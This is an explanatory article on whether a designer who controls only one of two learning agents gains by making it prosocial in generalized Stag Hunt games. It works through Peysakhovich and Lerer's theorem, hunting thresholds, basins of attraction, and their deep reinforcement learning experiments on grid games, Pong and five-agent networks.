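# Should a designer who controls only one of two agents make it prosocial?

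## What exactly is being asked?

In game theory and machine learning, a prosocial agent gives weight to other agents' payoffs as well as its own. Someone who could set the objectives of every agent in a group would have an obvious reason to make them all prosocial, since the whole group stands to gain. That reason doesn't apply to a designer who controls only one agent and wants only that agent to do well. Such a designer would make the agent prosocial only as a means to the agent's own payoff.

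A recent bond trade shows the designer's position. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how Microsoft and the bank BNY used AI agents to negotiate a deal in US Treasury securities in late 2026. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent what would count as a satisfactory transaction. The two agents haggled and agreed on a price, and humans approved it. Microsoft could decide what its own agent aimed for, but BNY controlled the other agent. Suppose Microsoft could also have chosen how much its agent valued a good result for BNY. It would have had little reason to make its agent care about BNY while haggling over a single price, because whatever one side concedes, the other gains. Concern for the partner might help in decisions such as whether to join a shared negotiating system, where a firm that prepares alone wastes its money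 but two firms that both prepare may both benefit.

The question in this form comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017). In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, they argued that a designer who controls a single agent, and cares only about what that agent earns, can still do better in the long run by making it prosocial. Earlier work had changed both agents, which assumes that the designer controls both. In a conference abstract with the same title, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) call the task one of "agent design", in a world that also contains learning agents "which we do not control".

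### The Stag Hunt

The game in their title goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, according to *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). In the passage, a party sets out to catch a deer, and everyone knows that each hunter must stay at his post, but if a hare runs past one of them, he will go after it. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat. If both row, both get the outcome they like best. If only one rows, the boat goes nowhere and he has wasted his effort.

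A game with two players and two actions fits in a small table called a payoff matrix. Each cell shows what the two agents earn for that combination of row and column, with the designer's agent's payoff first. The letters represent the general case, and the numbers are one example used throughout.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | h, h (2, 2) | g, c (−1, 1) |
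| **Agent forages** | c, g (1, −1) | m, m (1, 1) |

Let h be the payoff when both agents hunt, g the payoff for hunting alone, c the payoff for foraging while the other hunts, and m the payoff when both forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer call a game a generalized Stag Hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. Because h > c, neither agent gains by deserting a partner who hunts, and because m > g, neither gains by hunting when the partner forages. Because c ≥ m, a forager loses nothing when the partner hunts instead of foraging, and may even gain a little (from less competition for hares, for instance), so a mismatch hurts only the hunter.

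An agent's best reply is the action that earns it most, given what the other agent does. In the example, the best reply to Hunt is Hunt, since 2 beats 1, and the best reply to Forage is Forage, since 1 beats −1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither agent can raise its own payoff by changing alone. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which the agents do not randomise, one where both hunt and one where both forage. In a third, each agent mixes its actions at random, but this equilibrium is unstable, and learning carries the agents away from it. Unlike in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, the best outcome for both agents in the Stag Hunt is an equilibrium, and their difficulty is in reaching it.

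### How learning picks an equilibrium

Two agents would hunt if they could read the table and trust each other, but these agents start out ignorant of the game and learn it by playing. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume what they call reactive training, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward. It treats the other agent as one more feature of its surroundings and has no model of its partner as a learner. It also doesn't use strategies such as "hunt only if the partner hunted last time", so the past affects its choices only through what it has learned.

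If two such learners settle on fixed actions, those actions form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise one learner would still be finding something better to do. But there are two equilibria here, and knowing that learning settles down does not tell us which one it will reach. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that standard learning methods provably converge once they are near a stable equilibrium, but that the proof does not establish which equilibrium that will be.

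A simple model makes the selection visible. Give each agent a belief p, the probability it assigns to its partner hunting. In every round each agent plays its best reply to that belief, sees what the partner did, and moves the belief in the matching direction. Hunting is worth p × h + (1 − p) × g on average, and foraging is worth p × c + (1 − p) × m. Setting the two equal gives the hunting threshold, the lowest p at which the agent will hunt:

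p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c)

With the example's numbers this is 2/3, so hunting is worth the risk only if the agent thinks its partner is at least that likely to hunt too.

If both agents begin with beliefs above 2/3, both hunt, each sees the other hunt, and both beliefs rise, so the pair hunts in every later round. If both begin below 2/3, both forage, both beliefs fall, and the pair never hunts. If one begins at 0.8 and the other at 0.5, the confident agent hunts alone and loses confidence, while the doubtful one sees its partner hunt and gains confidence. The outcome then depends on whose belief crosses 2/3 first, and therefore on how fast each agent learns.

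An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. If every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely, both agents start above the threshold in one case in nine and are sure to end up hunting. In four cases in nine, both start below it and are sure to end up foraging. In the remaining four, the contested cases, one agent starts on each side.

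The threshold p* depends on all four payoffs, including those for outcomes in which no pair ever settles. If hunting together pays 2 and foraging pays 1, p* is 2/3 when the lone hunter's payoff is −1, 5/6 when it is −4, and 1/2 when it is 0. The rewards at the two equilibria are the same in all three games, but the odds of reaching the good one are quite different.

### The better outcome and the safer one

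Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does, and some player more. In a Stag Hunt, that is always hunting the stag together. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action. In Skyrms's example, a hare is worth 3, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. At even odds, hunting the stag is worth only 2 on average, so a cautious player takes the hare.

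The test compares p* with 1/2. Forage is risk-dominant if p* is above 1/2, because even odds then do not justify hunting, and Hunt is risk-dominant if p* is below 1/2. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper states this the wrong way round.) In the running example p* is 2/3, so joint hunting is payoff-dominant but joint foraging is risk-dominant. The same outcome can be both. If hunting alone paid 0.5 instead of −1, p* would fall to 1/3, and joint hunting would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

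Where they do conflict, many learning processes favour safety. Skyrms reviews models in which a large population plays the game and successful strategies spread. A population in which everyone hunts hare stays there, because anyone who tries for the stag does worse. With some random experimentation, the population occasionally switches between hunting hare and hunting stag, but when the randomness is small it spends almost all its time hunting hare. These results apply to large populations, and a single pair of learners can more easily end up hunting either one.

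The agents' own traits can also affect which outcome they reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tests learners with adjustable risk aversion in a multi-step Stag Hunt. Playing the same game, the more risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hare, with a combined return near 20, and the less risk-averse pairs settled on hunting stag, with a combined return near 60. But when the experimenters made a partner's behaviour noisy, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while the hare hunters' held up.

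Skyrms also offers a fable in which one player has great influence. Everyone in a group plays the Stag Hunt with a central figure, the Huntsman, who revises his strategy much less often than the others do. If all are hunting hare and the Huntsman happens to switch to stag, the others will probably follow within two rounds. They follow just as quickly when he switches from stag to hare, and in the long run the group spends about half its time in each state. Because the Huntsman is slow to revise his strategy, the group hunts stag far more often than in the large-population models.

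### Making one agent care

The designer in this problem cannot change the game or the partner. What it can change is the quantity its own agent tries to maximise. Peysakhovich and Lerer do this with one number, the prosociality weight α:

utility = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff

An agent's α is the weight it gives the other agent's payoff. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 0.5 it counts the two payoffs equally, and at α = 1 it is selfless and ignores its own. In a generalized Stag Hunt, raising either agent's α provably enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting.

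The agent learns from this altered utility, but the designer judges it by its payoff in the original table, so making the agent prosocial helps the designer only if that payoff goes up. Suppose a selfless agent hunts alone every round while its partner forages. Its payoff is −1 and its partner's is 1, so its utility is 1, the same as a selfish agent would get from foraging. Yet its designer loses 2 points a round compared with foraging. If utility were the measure of success, a designer could make any agent look successful by having it value whatever happens to occur.

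There is also a case for keeping α moderate. As long as α is no higher than 0.5, the agent will give up some of its own payoff only when its partner gains more than it loses. Above 0.5, it may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain, which is bad for the designer and lowers the pair's total payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore compare α = 0 with α = 0.5 in their experiments.

### Three meanings of "better"

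A claim that prosocial agents do better can refer to any of three quantities. The first is the designer's own payoff, which is what the designer in this problem wants. Peysakhovich and Lerer's 2018 abstract plots this measure, the payoff "to our agent", for its main results. The second is the joint total of both agents' payoffs. The third is the chance that learning ends at the better equilibrium, which is the subject of the theorem about basins.

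Much of the related literature measures success by the agents' combined reward. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) calls the payoff-dominant equilibrium "prosocial" because the sum of rewards is larger there than at any other equilibrium. An organiser with a say over every agent will naturally think this way. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which employees each sent an agent to trade books with other people's agents, the goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. An employee who had only one agent and wanted only a good book would have judged success by the book they got.

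In a symmetric Stag Hunt, the three measures rise and fall together. Suppose a pair ends up hunting with probability q and otherwise ends up foraging. In the running example, the designer can expect 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, per round after learning has settled, and the joint total is twice that. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the designer's expected payoff rises from 1.3 to 1.6 and the joint total from 2.6 to 3.2. This is why Peysakhovich and Lerer can draw a conclusion about the designer's earnings from a proof about basins.

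Whether the joint total and the designer's own score rise together depends on the game. If an agent with α = 0.5 can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, it will do so every time. The joint total then rises by 2, but the designer loses 1 point. An experiment that reported only the total would make prosociality look like a success.

Even within the Stag Hunt, the chance of ending at the better equilibrium leaves out the points the designer loses along the way. In the running example, each round of hunting alone earns 2 points fewer than foraging, and each later round of hunting together earns 1 point more. It therefore takes two rounds of hunting together to make up for each round of hunting alone.

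## Why does one prosocial agent help in a Stag Hunt?

A selfish agent deciding whether to hunt considers only what it would lose by hunting alone. A prosocial agent also counts its partner's payoff, which is safe if the partner forages instead. This makes hunting alone look less bad, so the agent needs less confidence in its partner before it will hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in a generalized Stag Hunt, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent's prosociality weight α rises. If one agent's α is high enough, learning can converge only to joint hunting.

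### The threshold falls as α rises

When both agents hunt, each earns h, so the agent's utility is h whatever its α. When both forage, its utility is m for the same reason. The weight matters only when the two agents act differently:

| Agent's utility | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | h | g + α(c − g) |
| **Agent forages** | c − α(c − g) | m |

Here c − g is the gap between the forager's payoff and the lone hunter's. Prosociality favours Hunt because it raises the agent's utility from hunting alone by α times this gap and lowers its utility from foraging beside a hunter by the same amount.

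As before, let p be the probability that the agent assigns to its partner hunting. The agent hunts if

p × h + (1 − p) × (g + α(c − g)) ≥ p × (c − α(c − g)) + (1 − p) × m

Gathering the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

p × (h − c + α(c − g)) ≥ (1 − p) × (m − g − α(c − g))

The left side is the agent's gain from hunting if the partner hunts, times the probability of that. The right side is its loss from hunting if the partner forages, again times the probability. Moving everything that contains p to the left makes the two α terms there cancel:

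p × (h + m − g − c) ≥ (m − g) − α(c − g)

Dividing gives the hunting threshold of a prosocial agent:

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

At α = 0, this is the selfish threshold from the previous section. The Stag Hunt inequalities make both the denominator and c − g positive, so p* falls linearly as α rises. In the running example, p* = (2 − 2α)/3, so the threshold is 2/3 for a selfish agent and 1/3 at α = 0.5.

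If an agent weights both players' payoffs equally (α = 0.5), the threshold is below 1/2 in every generalized Stag Hunt, however badly a lone hunter fares. Such an agent gets the same utility from a mismatch whichever player is hunting. If it thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, the mismatches cancel out of the comparison, and it hunts because h is larger than m.

A lower threshold enlarges the region in which both agents start out willing to hunt. It also helps in the contested cases. Suppose two pairs start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, but the designer's agent has a lower threshold in one pair. That agent hunts whenever its selfish counterpart would. Its partner therefore sees at least as much hunting, becomes at least as confident, and hunts at least as often, which keeps the agent's own belief at least as high. So any starting beliefs that lead the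 selfish pair to joint hunting also lead the other pair there, as long as seeing more hunting never makes a learner less confident.

### Why the designer's own payoff rises

Changing an agent's utility changes the game it is learning to play, which could in principle remove the good equilibrium or add a bad one. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore check the equilibria before they compare basins. Joint hunting gives both agents h, the highest payoff in the table. If either agent deserts, the two payoffs become c and g. Any weighted average of these is below h because both are, so no α can make desertion attractive. A mismatch can't become an equilibrium either, because the forager would always rather join the hunter. Prosociality can therefore remove only the joint foraging equilibrium.

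The designer gains from the larger basin because α does not change what its agent actually earns at either equilibrium, so better odds of joint hunting raise the agent's expected payoff, just as they would for a selfish agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer state their conclusion in terms of an agent's "(expected) payoff after convergence", which excludes any losses while its partner is still learning.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* criticises this kind of method for assuming that a central supervisor can force all the agents to be altruistic. The objection is fair for schemes that alter both agents' rewards. The one-agent theorem partly answers it, because a designer who relies on the theorem needs to control only its own agent.

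### How far the odds move

Suppose again that every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely. In the running example, an equal-weight agent starts above its threshold two-thirds of the time, and a selfish agent one-third of the time. Making one agent prosocial therefore raises the share of starts certain to end in joint hunting from 1/9 to 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and cuts the share certain to end in joint foraging from 4/9 to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. With two equal-weight agents, the shares are 4/9 and 1/9.

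With one prosocial agent, the outcome from the remaining 5/9 of starts depends on who learns faster. For example, suppose the designer's agent begins with a belief of 0.5 and its selfish partner with 0.6, and each moves its belief a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen. If both were selfish, both would start below 2/3 and forage forever. An equal-weight agent hunts instead. After two rounds, its belief has dropped to 0.405, still above 1/3, while its partner's has risen to 0.676, just above 2/3, so both hunt from the third round on. But if the partner moves its belief only a fiftieth of the way each time, its belief is still about 0.63 after four rounds, when the agent's falls below 1/3. Both then forage from that point on.

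Settling the contested cases takes a particular learning rule. As Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, point out, Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem does not analyse the dynamics of a learning algorithm. They study policy gradient, in which each agent repeatedly shifts its probability of hunting in whichever direction raises its expected reward. For selfish agents with random starting probabilities, they write h − c = ε(m − g), with ε between 0 and 1, and prove that the chance of reaching joint hunting is at most

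(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

In the running example ε is 1/2, and the bound is 5/9. The bound in effect counts every start as ending in hunting except the 4/9 that are certain to end in foraging. The true share is much lower. If the agents take small steps, they end up hunting only when their starting probabilities of hunting add up to more than 4/3, which is true of 2/9 of starts, or about 22%.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the exact share of starting points that lead to joint hunting under another rule, replicator dynamics. Under this rule, an action becomes more probable in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's current average. In their Stag Hunt, with h = 5, g = 0, c = 4 and m = 2, 26.4% of evenly spread starting points lead to joint hunting. The rule depends only on the difference in payoff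 between hunting and foraging for each action of the partner. Hunting's payoff is 1 higher than foraging's when the partner hunts and 2 lower when the partner forages. The running example has the same differences, so the 26.4% applies there too.

With one equal-weight agent in the running example, the share is exactly one half under either rule. The designer's agent now gains 2 in utility by hunting when its partner hunts and loses 1 by hunting when its partner forages, while its selfish partner gains 1 and loses 2 in the same situations. The game stays the same if we swap the two agents and also swap the names of the two actions, so a learning rule that treats both agents and both actions alike must give the two equilibria equally large basins.

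| Share of starting points, running example | No prosocial agent | One (α = 0.5) | Two (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to end in joint hunting | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Certain to end in joint foraging | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Contested | 4/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| End in joint hunting, policy gradient with small steps | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| End in joint hunting, replicator dynamics | 26% | 50% | 74% |

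Under replicator dynamics, making its agent prosocial raises the designer's expected payoff from about 1.26 to 1.50 per round after learning has settled. However, the designer bears the early losses more often, because an equal-weight agent begins by hunting alone in 4/9 of all starts, compared with 2/9 for the designer's agent when both agents are selfish.

### When hunting alone is very costly

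In the running example, one equal-weight agent is just enough to make the odds even. In riskier games, one is not enough. The previous section's test of risk dominance, which compared the threshold with 1/2, assumed that both agents had the same threshold. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* gives the general test, which also covers agents that differ: the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. In the running example, the products for hunting and foraging are 1 and 4 with two selfish agents, 2 and 2 with one equal-weight agent, and 4 and 1 with two equal-weight agents.

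These are the same proportions as the shares of starts certain to end in each equilibrium, because an agent's loss from deserting a joint hunt is proportional to 1 − p* and its loss from abandoning joint foraging is proportional to p*. The constant of proportionality, h + m − g − c, does not depend on α. Hunting is therefore risk-dominant exactly when the two agents' thresholds add up to less than 1.

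Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare two separate properties, risk dominance and having the largest basin, in games whose two players may differ, as when only one agent is prosocial. In a generalized Stag Hunt with one prosocial agent, the two properties coincide under replicator dynamics. If the thresholds add up to 1, each equilibrium is reached from half of the starting points, by the swapping argument. Lowering a threshold from there can only enlarge the basin of joint hunting.

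Hunting alone is much worse in the medium-risk game in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, which has the payoffs of the running example except that a lone hunter gets −6. The selfish threshold is then 7/8 and the equal-weight threshold 7/16. Making one agent equal-weight raises the share of starts certain to end in hunting from 1/64 (under 2%) to 9/128 (7%), and halves the share certain to end in foraging from 77% to 38%. But the two thresholds still add up to more than 1, so most starts lead to foraging under replicator dynamics. The obstacle is the selfish partner, which must be 7/8 sure that the other agent will hunt before it will hunt too. Joint hunting would become risk-dominant only if both agents were equal-weight.

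When a forager gains nothing from its partner's hunting (c = m), as here, joint hunting is risk-dominant for two selfish agents only if the loss from hunting alone, m − g, is smaller than the gain from hunting together, h − m. If one agent weighs both agents' payoffs equally, the loss need only be less than twice the gain. If both do, joint hunting is risk-dominant however large the loss.

### When is joint hunting guaranteed?

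The second half of the theorem concerns the weight at which the threshold reaches zero. Setting p* = 0 gives

α* = (m − g) / (c − g)

At α*, Hunt is weakly dominant for the agent because it gives the same utility as Forage against a forager and more against a hunter. Above α*, Hunt is strictly better whatever the partner does. An agent like this ends up always hunting, and since h > c, a selfish partner that learns from its own rewards will find that hunting earns it more than foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that even in a true Stag Hunt, this depends on the partner being adaptive enough to learn.

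The guarantee's threshold, α*, is below 1 if a forager gains something when its partner hunts (c > m). If the forager gains nothing (c = m), α* is 1, so only a selfless agent qualifies. An early version of the paper placed α* strictly below 1 in every generalized Stag Hunt, which is wrong when c = m. A later version allows α* = 1.

The case c = m is common. It includes the running example, the Stag Hunt that opens Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper, and Hume's rowing boat, where a man who sits idle gets nowhere whether or not the other man rows. The early version also mentions weak-link games, in which each agent chooses how much effort to make and output depends on the lower of the two efforts. The lazier agent gets nothing from its partner's extra effort, so c = m in these games too. When c = m, the threshold still falls as α rises, and the designer still gains from better odds. But no agent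 that gives any weight to its own payoff will hunt with a partner that is sure to forage, because hunting would lower its own payoff without raising its partner's.

Even a selfless agent gets a weaker guarantee than the theorem suggests, because α* produces a tie. In the running example, a selfless agent is indifferent between its two actions if the partner is certain to forage. In the simple belief model the tie hardly matters, because the slightest chance that the partner will hunt makes the agent hunt in every round. But when agents learn gradually, as under replicator dynamics, the partner may stop hunting before the selfless agent has had much reason to hunt more often, and then neither has any reason to change. Solving the equations for the running example gives joint hunting from about 81% of starting points. The problem disappears if the partner keeps experimenting occasionally, because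 each time it hunts, the selfless agent becomes a little more inclined to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer include such experimentation in their simulations of the matrix game, where each agent chooses at random 5% of the time.

A designer would much rather have the guarantee at equal weight than have to build a selfless agent. This requires α* ≤ 0.5, which works out as

c + g ≥ 2m

The left side is the joint total when one agent hunts alone, and the right side is the joint total when both forage. So an equal-weight agent always hunts if hunting alone does not lower the joint total. The condition fails in the running example because hunting alone lowers the total from 2 to 0.

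Panageas and Piliouras's game just meets this condition, since 4 + 0 = 2 × 2. Selfish agents with the same starting probabilities learn identically in that game and in the running example, but an equal-weight agent has a threshold of 0 in their game and 1/3 in the running example. The thresholds differ because an agent that starts to hunt raises a foraging partner's payoff from 2 to 4 in their game, while in the running example the partner gets 1 either way. A designer therefore can't tell how much prosociality will help just by watching selfish agents learn. The designer also has to know how its agent's hunting affects the payoff of a partner that forages.

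### More than two strategies

Most tasks offer more than two options. Peysakhovich and Lerer extend the result to symmetric games with N strategies, provided that every pair of strategies, taken alone, forms a generalized Stag Hunt. Their corollary is that if either agent's α is high enough, learning can end only with both agents playing the strategy that earns them the most when both play it.

Their proof starts from the fact that the agent's utility approaches its partner's payoff as α approaches 1. Within any pair of strategies, the better one then does at least as well as the worse one against both members of the pair. From this they conclude that each better-ranked strategy weakly dominates each worse-ranked one. But dominance requires the better strategy to do at least as well against every strategy the partner might play, and the pairwise conditions don't ensure this because they cover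 only the two strategies in each pair.

A three-strategy game shows the gap. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and swapping the two roles gives the partner's.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | 2.5 | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent plays 3** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Every pair of strategies here is a generalized Stag Hunt. For strategies 1 and 2, for example, 3 > 2.5 ≥ 2 > −1. Suppose the partner plays strategy 3. If the agent plays strategy 1, it earns −1 and the partner earns 0.5, so the agent's utility is 1.5α − 1. If the agent plays strategy 2, it still earns −1 but the partner earns 1, so the agent's utility is 2α − 1. The agent therefore prefers strategy 2 whenever α > 0, so strategy 1 does not dominate strategy 2, and this step of the proof fails.

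The conclusion still holds in this game. Suppose the partner starts at strategy 3, the designer's agent has α = 0.9, and the two take turns switching to their best reply. The agent moves to 2, and the selfish partner follows because 2 is the best reply to 2. Against a partner playing 2, the agent gets a utility of 2 from matching and 3.5α − 1 from playing 1. The second is larger when α is above 6/7 (about 0.86), so the agent moves to 1 and the partner follows again, which takes the pair from the second-best equilibrium to the best.

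The same climb works in general if the Stag Hunt inequalities are all strict, so that c > m within every pair, and α is close enough to 1. A selfish partner's best reply is always to match, because within each pair h > c and m > g. Now suppose that the partner is playing some strategy k other than the best. A selfless agent judges its options by what the partner would earn:

- If the agent plays something better-ranked than k, the partner earns more than when both play k, because c > m.
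- If the agent plays something worse-ranked, the partner is in the position of a lone hunter and earns less.

So the agent always moves up the ranking, and the partner follows. With N strategies, they reach the best equilibrium after at most N − 1 such moves and stay there. Because every comparison is strict, the argument also holds for α slightly below 1. It does not cover weak-link games, where c = m and a selfless agent facing a low-effort partner is indifferent between matching the partner's effort and working harder.

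With a more moderate α, the agents can stop short of the best equilibrium. In the three-strategy game, an agent with α = 0.7 will leave strategy 3 for strategy 2 and bring its partner with it, but it won't go on to strategy 1. The designer then earns 2 per round, compared with 0 if both had stayed at strategy 3 and 3 at the best equilibrium. At α = 0.5, the agent is indifferent between leaving strategy 3 and staying, so equal weight may not be enough to make it leave.

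The argument also assumes that agents switch straight to their best replies. With two strategies, changing the learning rule altered the size of the basins but not the general result. The rule can matter far more with three strategies. *Basins of Attraction*, a paper on evolutionary games, constructs symmetric three-strategy games in which best-response learning and replicator dynamics lead to different equilibria from nearly every starting point. The paper attributes this to misleading actions, which let small differences between the learning rules build up. Showing that alternating best replies reach the best equilibrium therefore does not establish the corollary for gradual learners in every game with N strategies.

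## Does the result hold for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning?

The theorem is about agents that choose between two labelled actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network typically turns an image of the game into a move, and training adjusts the network towards moves that bring more reward. Hunting is then usually a long series of moves rather than a single action, and the agent may never discover it. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran simulations to see whether one prosocial agent still helps. It did in most of their two-player games, but it helped little in the grid game closest to the original Stag Hunt, and in larger groups the benefit depended on who played with whom.

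### The matrix game

The first experiment used the matrix game, with h = 2, m = c = 1 and a range of values for the lone hunter's payoff g. Both agents learned by policy gradient. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and the results average the last 100 rounds of 100 runs. In some runs both agents could be prosocial, while in others the partner was always selfish and only the other agent's α varied, as it would for a designer who controls one agent.

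Selfish pairs often ended up foraging, and did so more often when the payoff for hunting alone was worse. Making both agents prosocial led to more joint hunting, and making only one prosocial worked almost as well. The small-step calculation in the previous section gave a wider gap between one and two prosocial agents. For g = −1, 50% of starting points led to joint hunting with one equal-weight agent and 78% with two. The simulated agents differed from that idealised model in their starting points, step sizes and constant random experimentation, any of which can change the odds of joint hunting.

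### Three grid games and a version of Pong

In the grid games, two agents move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board. Each game has a safe strategy and a risky one that yields a higher reward if both agents adopt it.

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** The board holds a stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant earns 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points, but if both agents are on the stag's square together, each earns 5. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, though it can't catch one that keeps moving away.
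- **Harvest.** Plants appear young and later mature. Picking a young plant earns 1 point for the picker. Picking a mature one earns 2 points for both agents, whoever picks it. An agent that waits for a plant to mature risks losing it to the other agent.
- **Escalation.** One square lights up. If both agents step on it together, each earns 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent breaks off, the game ends and the other agent pays a penalty proportional to the length of the streak so far.

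Escalation has many equilibria, because the agents can settle on a streak of any length. Each further step earns one point but puts more at risk. Unlike a selfish agent, an equal-weight agent counts half of the penalty its partner would receive if it broke off, which gives it an added reason to continue. This makes it more willing to risk a longer streak, and makes continuing safer for its partner.

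Peysakhovich and Lerer also turned the video game Pong into a version of Escalation. Both players earn 1 point whenever either hits the ball. If one of them misses, the game ends and the other player, who would have scored in ordinary Pong, gets a penalty that grows with the number of hits.

The agents trained for 200,000 episodes each of Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, averaging 250 moves an episode, and for 500,000 shorter episodes of Escalation. They learned Escalation Pong from the screen's pixels over 380,000 games. Both agents began with random networks and learned only by playing each other.

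The first version of the paper reported that making one agent prosocial raised that agent's own reward in all three grid games, though least in Markov Stag Hunt. The later version still reported gains in Harvest and Escalation but withdrew the claim for Markov Stag Hunt, where one prosocial agent made little difference. In their 2018 abstract, Peysakhovich and Lerer wrote more cautiously that a single prosocial agent "can help".

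### Why Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt differ

Peysakhovich and Lerer trace the difference to the early stage of training, when both agents still move almost at random. Two agents wandering independently over 25 squares are on the same square about 4% of the time, so an agent that meets the stag early in training is nearly always alone. Suppose an agent loses 2 points when it meets the stag alone. It gains 5 when both agents meet the stag together, so a selfish agent loses about 1.7 points on average each time it meets the stag (0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 2).

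An equal-weight agent gives its own loss only half the weight, and its partner gains nothing from that loss, so meeting the stag alone lowers its utility by 1. A joint catch is still worth 5. Its average utility from meeting the stag is about −0.8, which is above the selfish agent's −1.7 but still negative. Ignoring the plants, meeting the stag would raise this agent's average utility only if its partner were there more than one time in six, compared with two times in seven for a selfish agent. Both agents therefore learn to run away. They then rarely meet the stag, so they have little chance to learn that catching it together is rewarding.

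In Harvest, agents don't have to be in the same place at the same time to learn the benefit of cooperation, because an agent wandering at random sometimes steps on a mature plant, which earns both agents 2 points. Prosociality also has a stronger effect on the choice between picking a young plant and waiting. An equal-weight agent gets 0.5 in utility from a young plant and 2 from a mature one, whichever agent picks it, so it loses utility by waiting only if the plant dies before anyone picks it. Its selfish partner then finds that the young plants it leaves alone usually survive to maturity, so the partner also does better by waiting. Until the partner learns this, the designer loses a real point whenever the partner takes a young plant that the designer's agent has left.

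Harvest also provides evidence that ease of discovery matters separately from payoffs. The experimenters varied how long plants stay young, which changes the share of possible policies that amount to waiting but not the payoff of either equilibrium. The agents' success changed as well. A designer who knows a game's payoffs exactly can therefore still misjudge how much prosociality will help, because the outcome also depends on what agents happen to discover.

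### Groups of five

With more than two players, one agent's influence depends on how the players are connected. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested three arrangements of five agents in 2017:

- In a star network, four outer agents each play only with the agent at the centre. Making the central agent prosocial helped greatly.
- In a fully connected network, every agent plays with every other. One prosocial agent did little.
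- In a weakest-link game, hunting succeeds only if everyone hunts. Even making all five agents prosocial was not enough.

The payoffs of the running example (2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −1 for a failed hunt) help explain the pattern. Suppose the prosocial agent always hunts, which is the best case for its influence. The table shows how likely each of the other agents must be to hunt before a selfish agent will hunt too. In the two networks, the selfish agent uses one action with all its partners and earns the average payoff from its games.

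| Arrangement | No agent is sure to hunt | One agent is sure to hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Star, seen by an outer agent | 67% (the centre) | Satisfied, if the centre is the sure hunter |
| Five agents, fully connected | 67% | 56% |
| Five agents, weakest link | 90% | 87% |

Each outer agent in a star has only one partner, the central agent, so the star is close to four two-player games that share an agent. A designer who controls an outer agent has much less influence than one who controls the central agent, because the central agent also has three other partners. In the fully connected network, an agent that is sure to hunt is only one of each other agent's four partners.

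The weakest-link result is more surprising, since all five agents were prosocial. Suppose each gives equal weight to all five payoffs. If the other four are hunting, an agent that joins them raises the group's average payoff from −0.6 to 2. If even one of the others is foraging, hunting lowers the average by 0.4. So the agent should hunt only if the chance that all four others will hunt is above about 13%. But if each agent starts out equally likely to hunt or forage, that chance is only about 6%, so all five would learn to forage.

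Larger groups make this harder. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a Stag Hunt for ten language-model agents in which the hunt succeeds only if all ten join. A successful hunt pays each hunter 20, a hare pays 12 and a failed hunt pays nothing. A selfish agent that treats the others' choices as independent will hunt only if it thinks each of them is at least about 94.5% likely to hunt. If one of those nine were certain to hunt, the required probability for each of the other eight would fall only to 93.8%. The study doesn't vary prosociality, but in a game with these rules one committed agent has almost no influence on whether the others hunt.

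### What later work found

Later studies have used these games, but those most similar to the 2017 experiments do not repeat the comparison the designer needs, between a pair of selfish agents and a pair with one prosocial agent.

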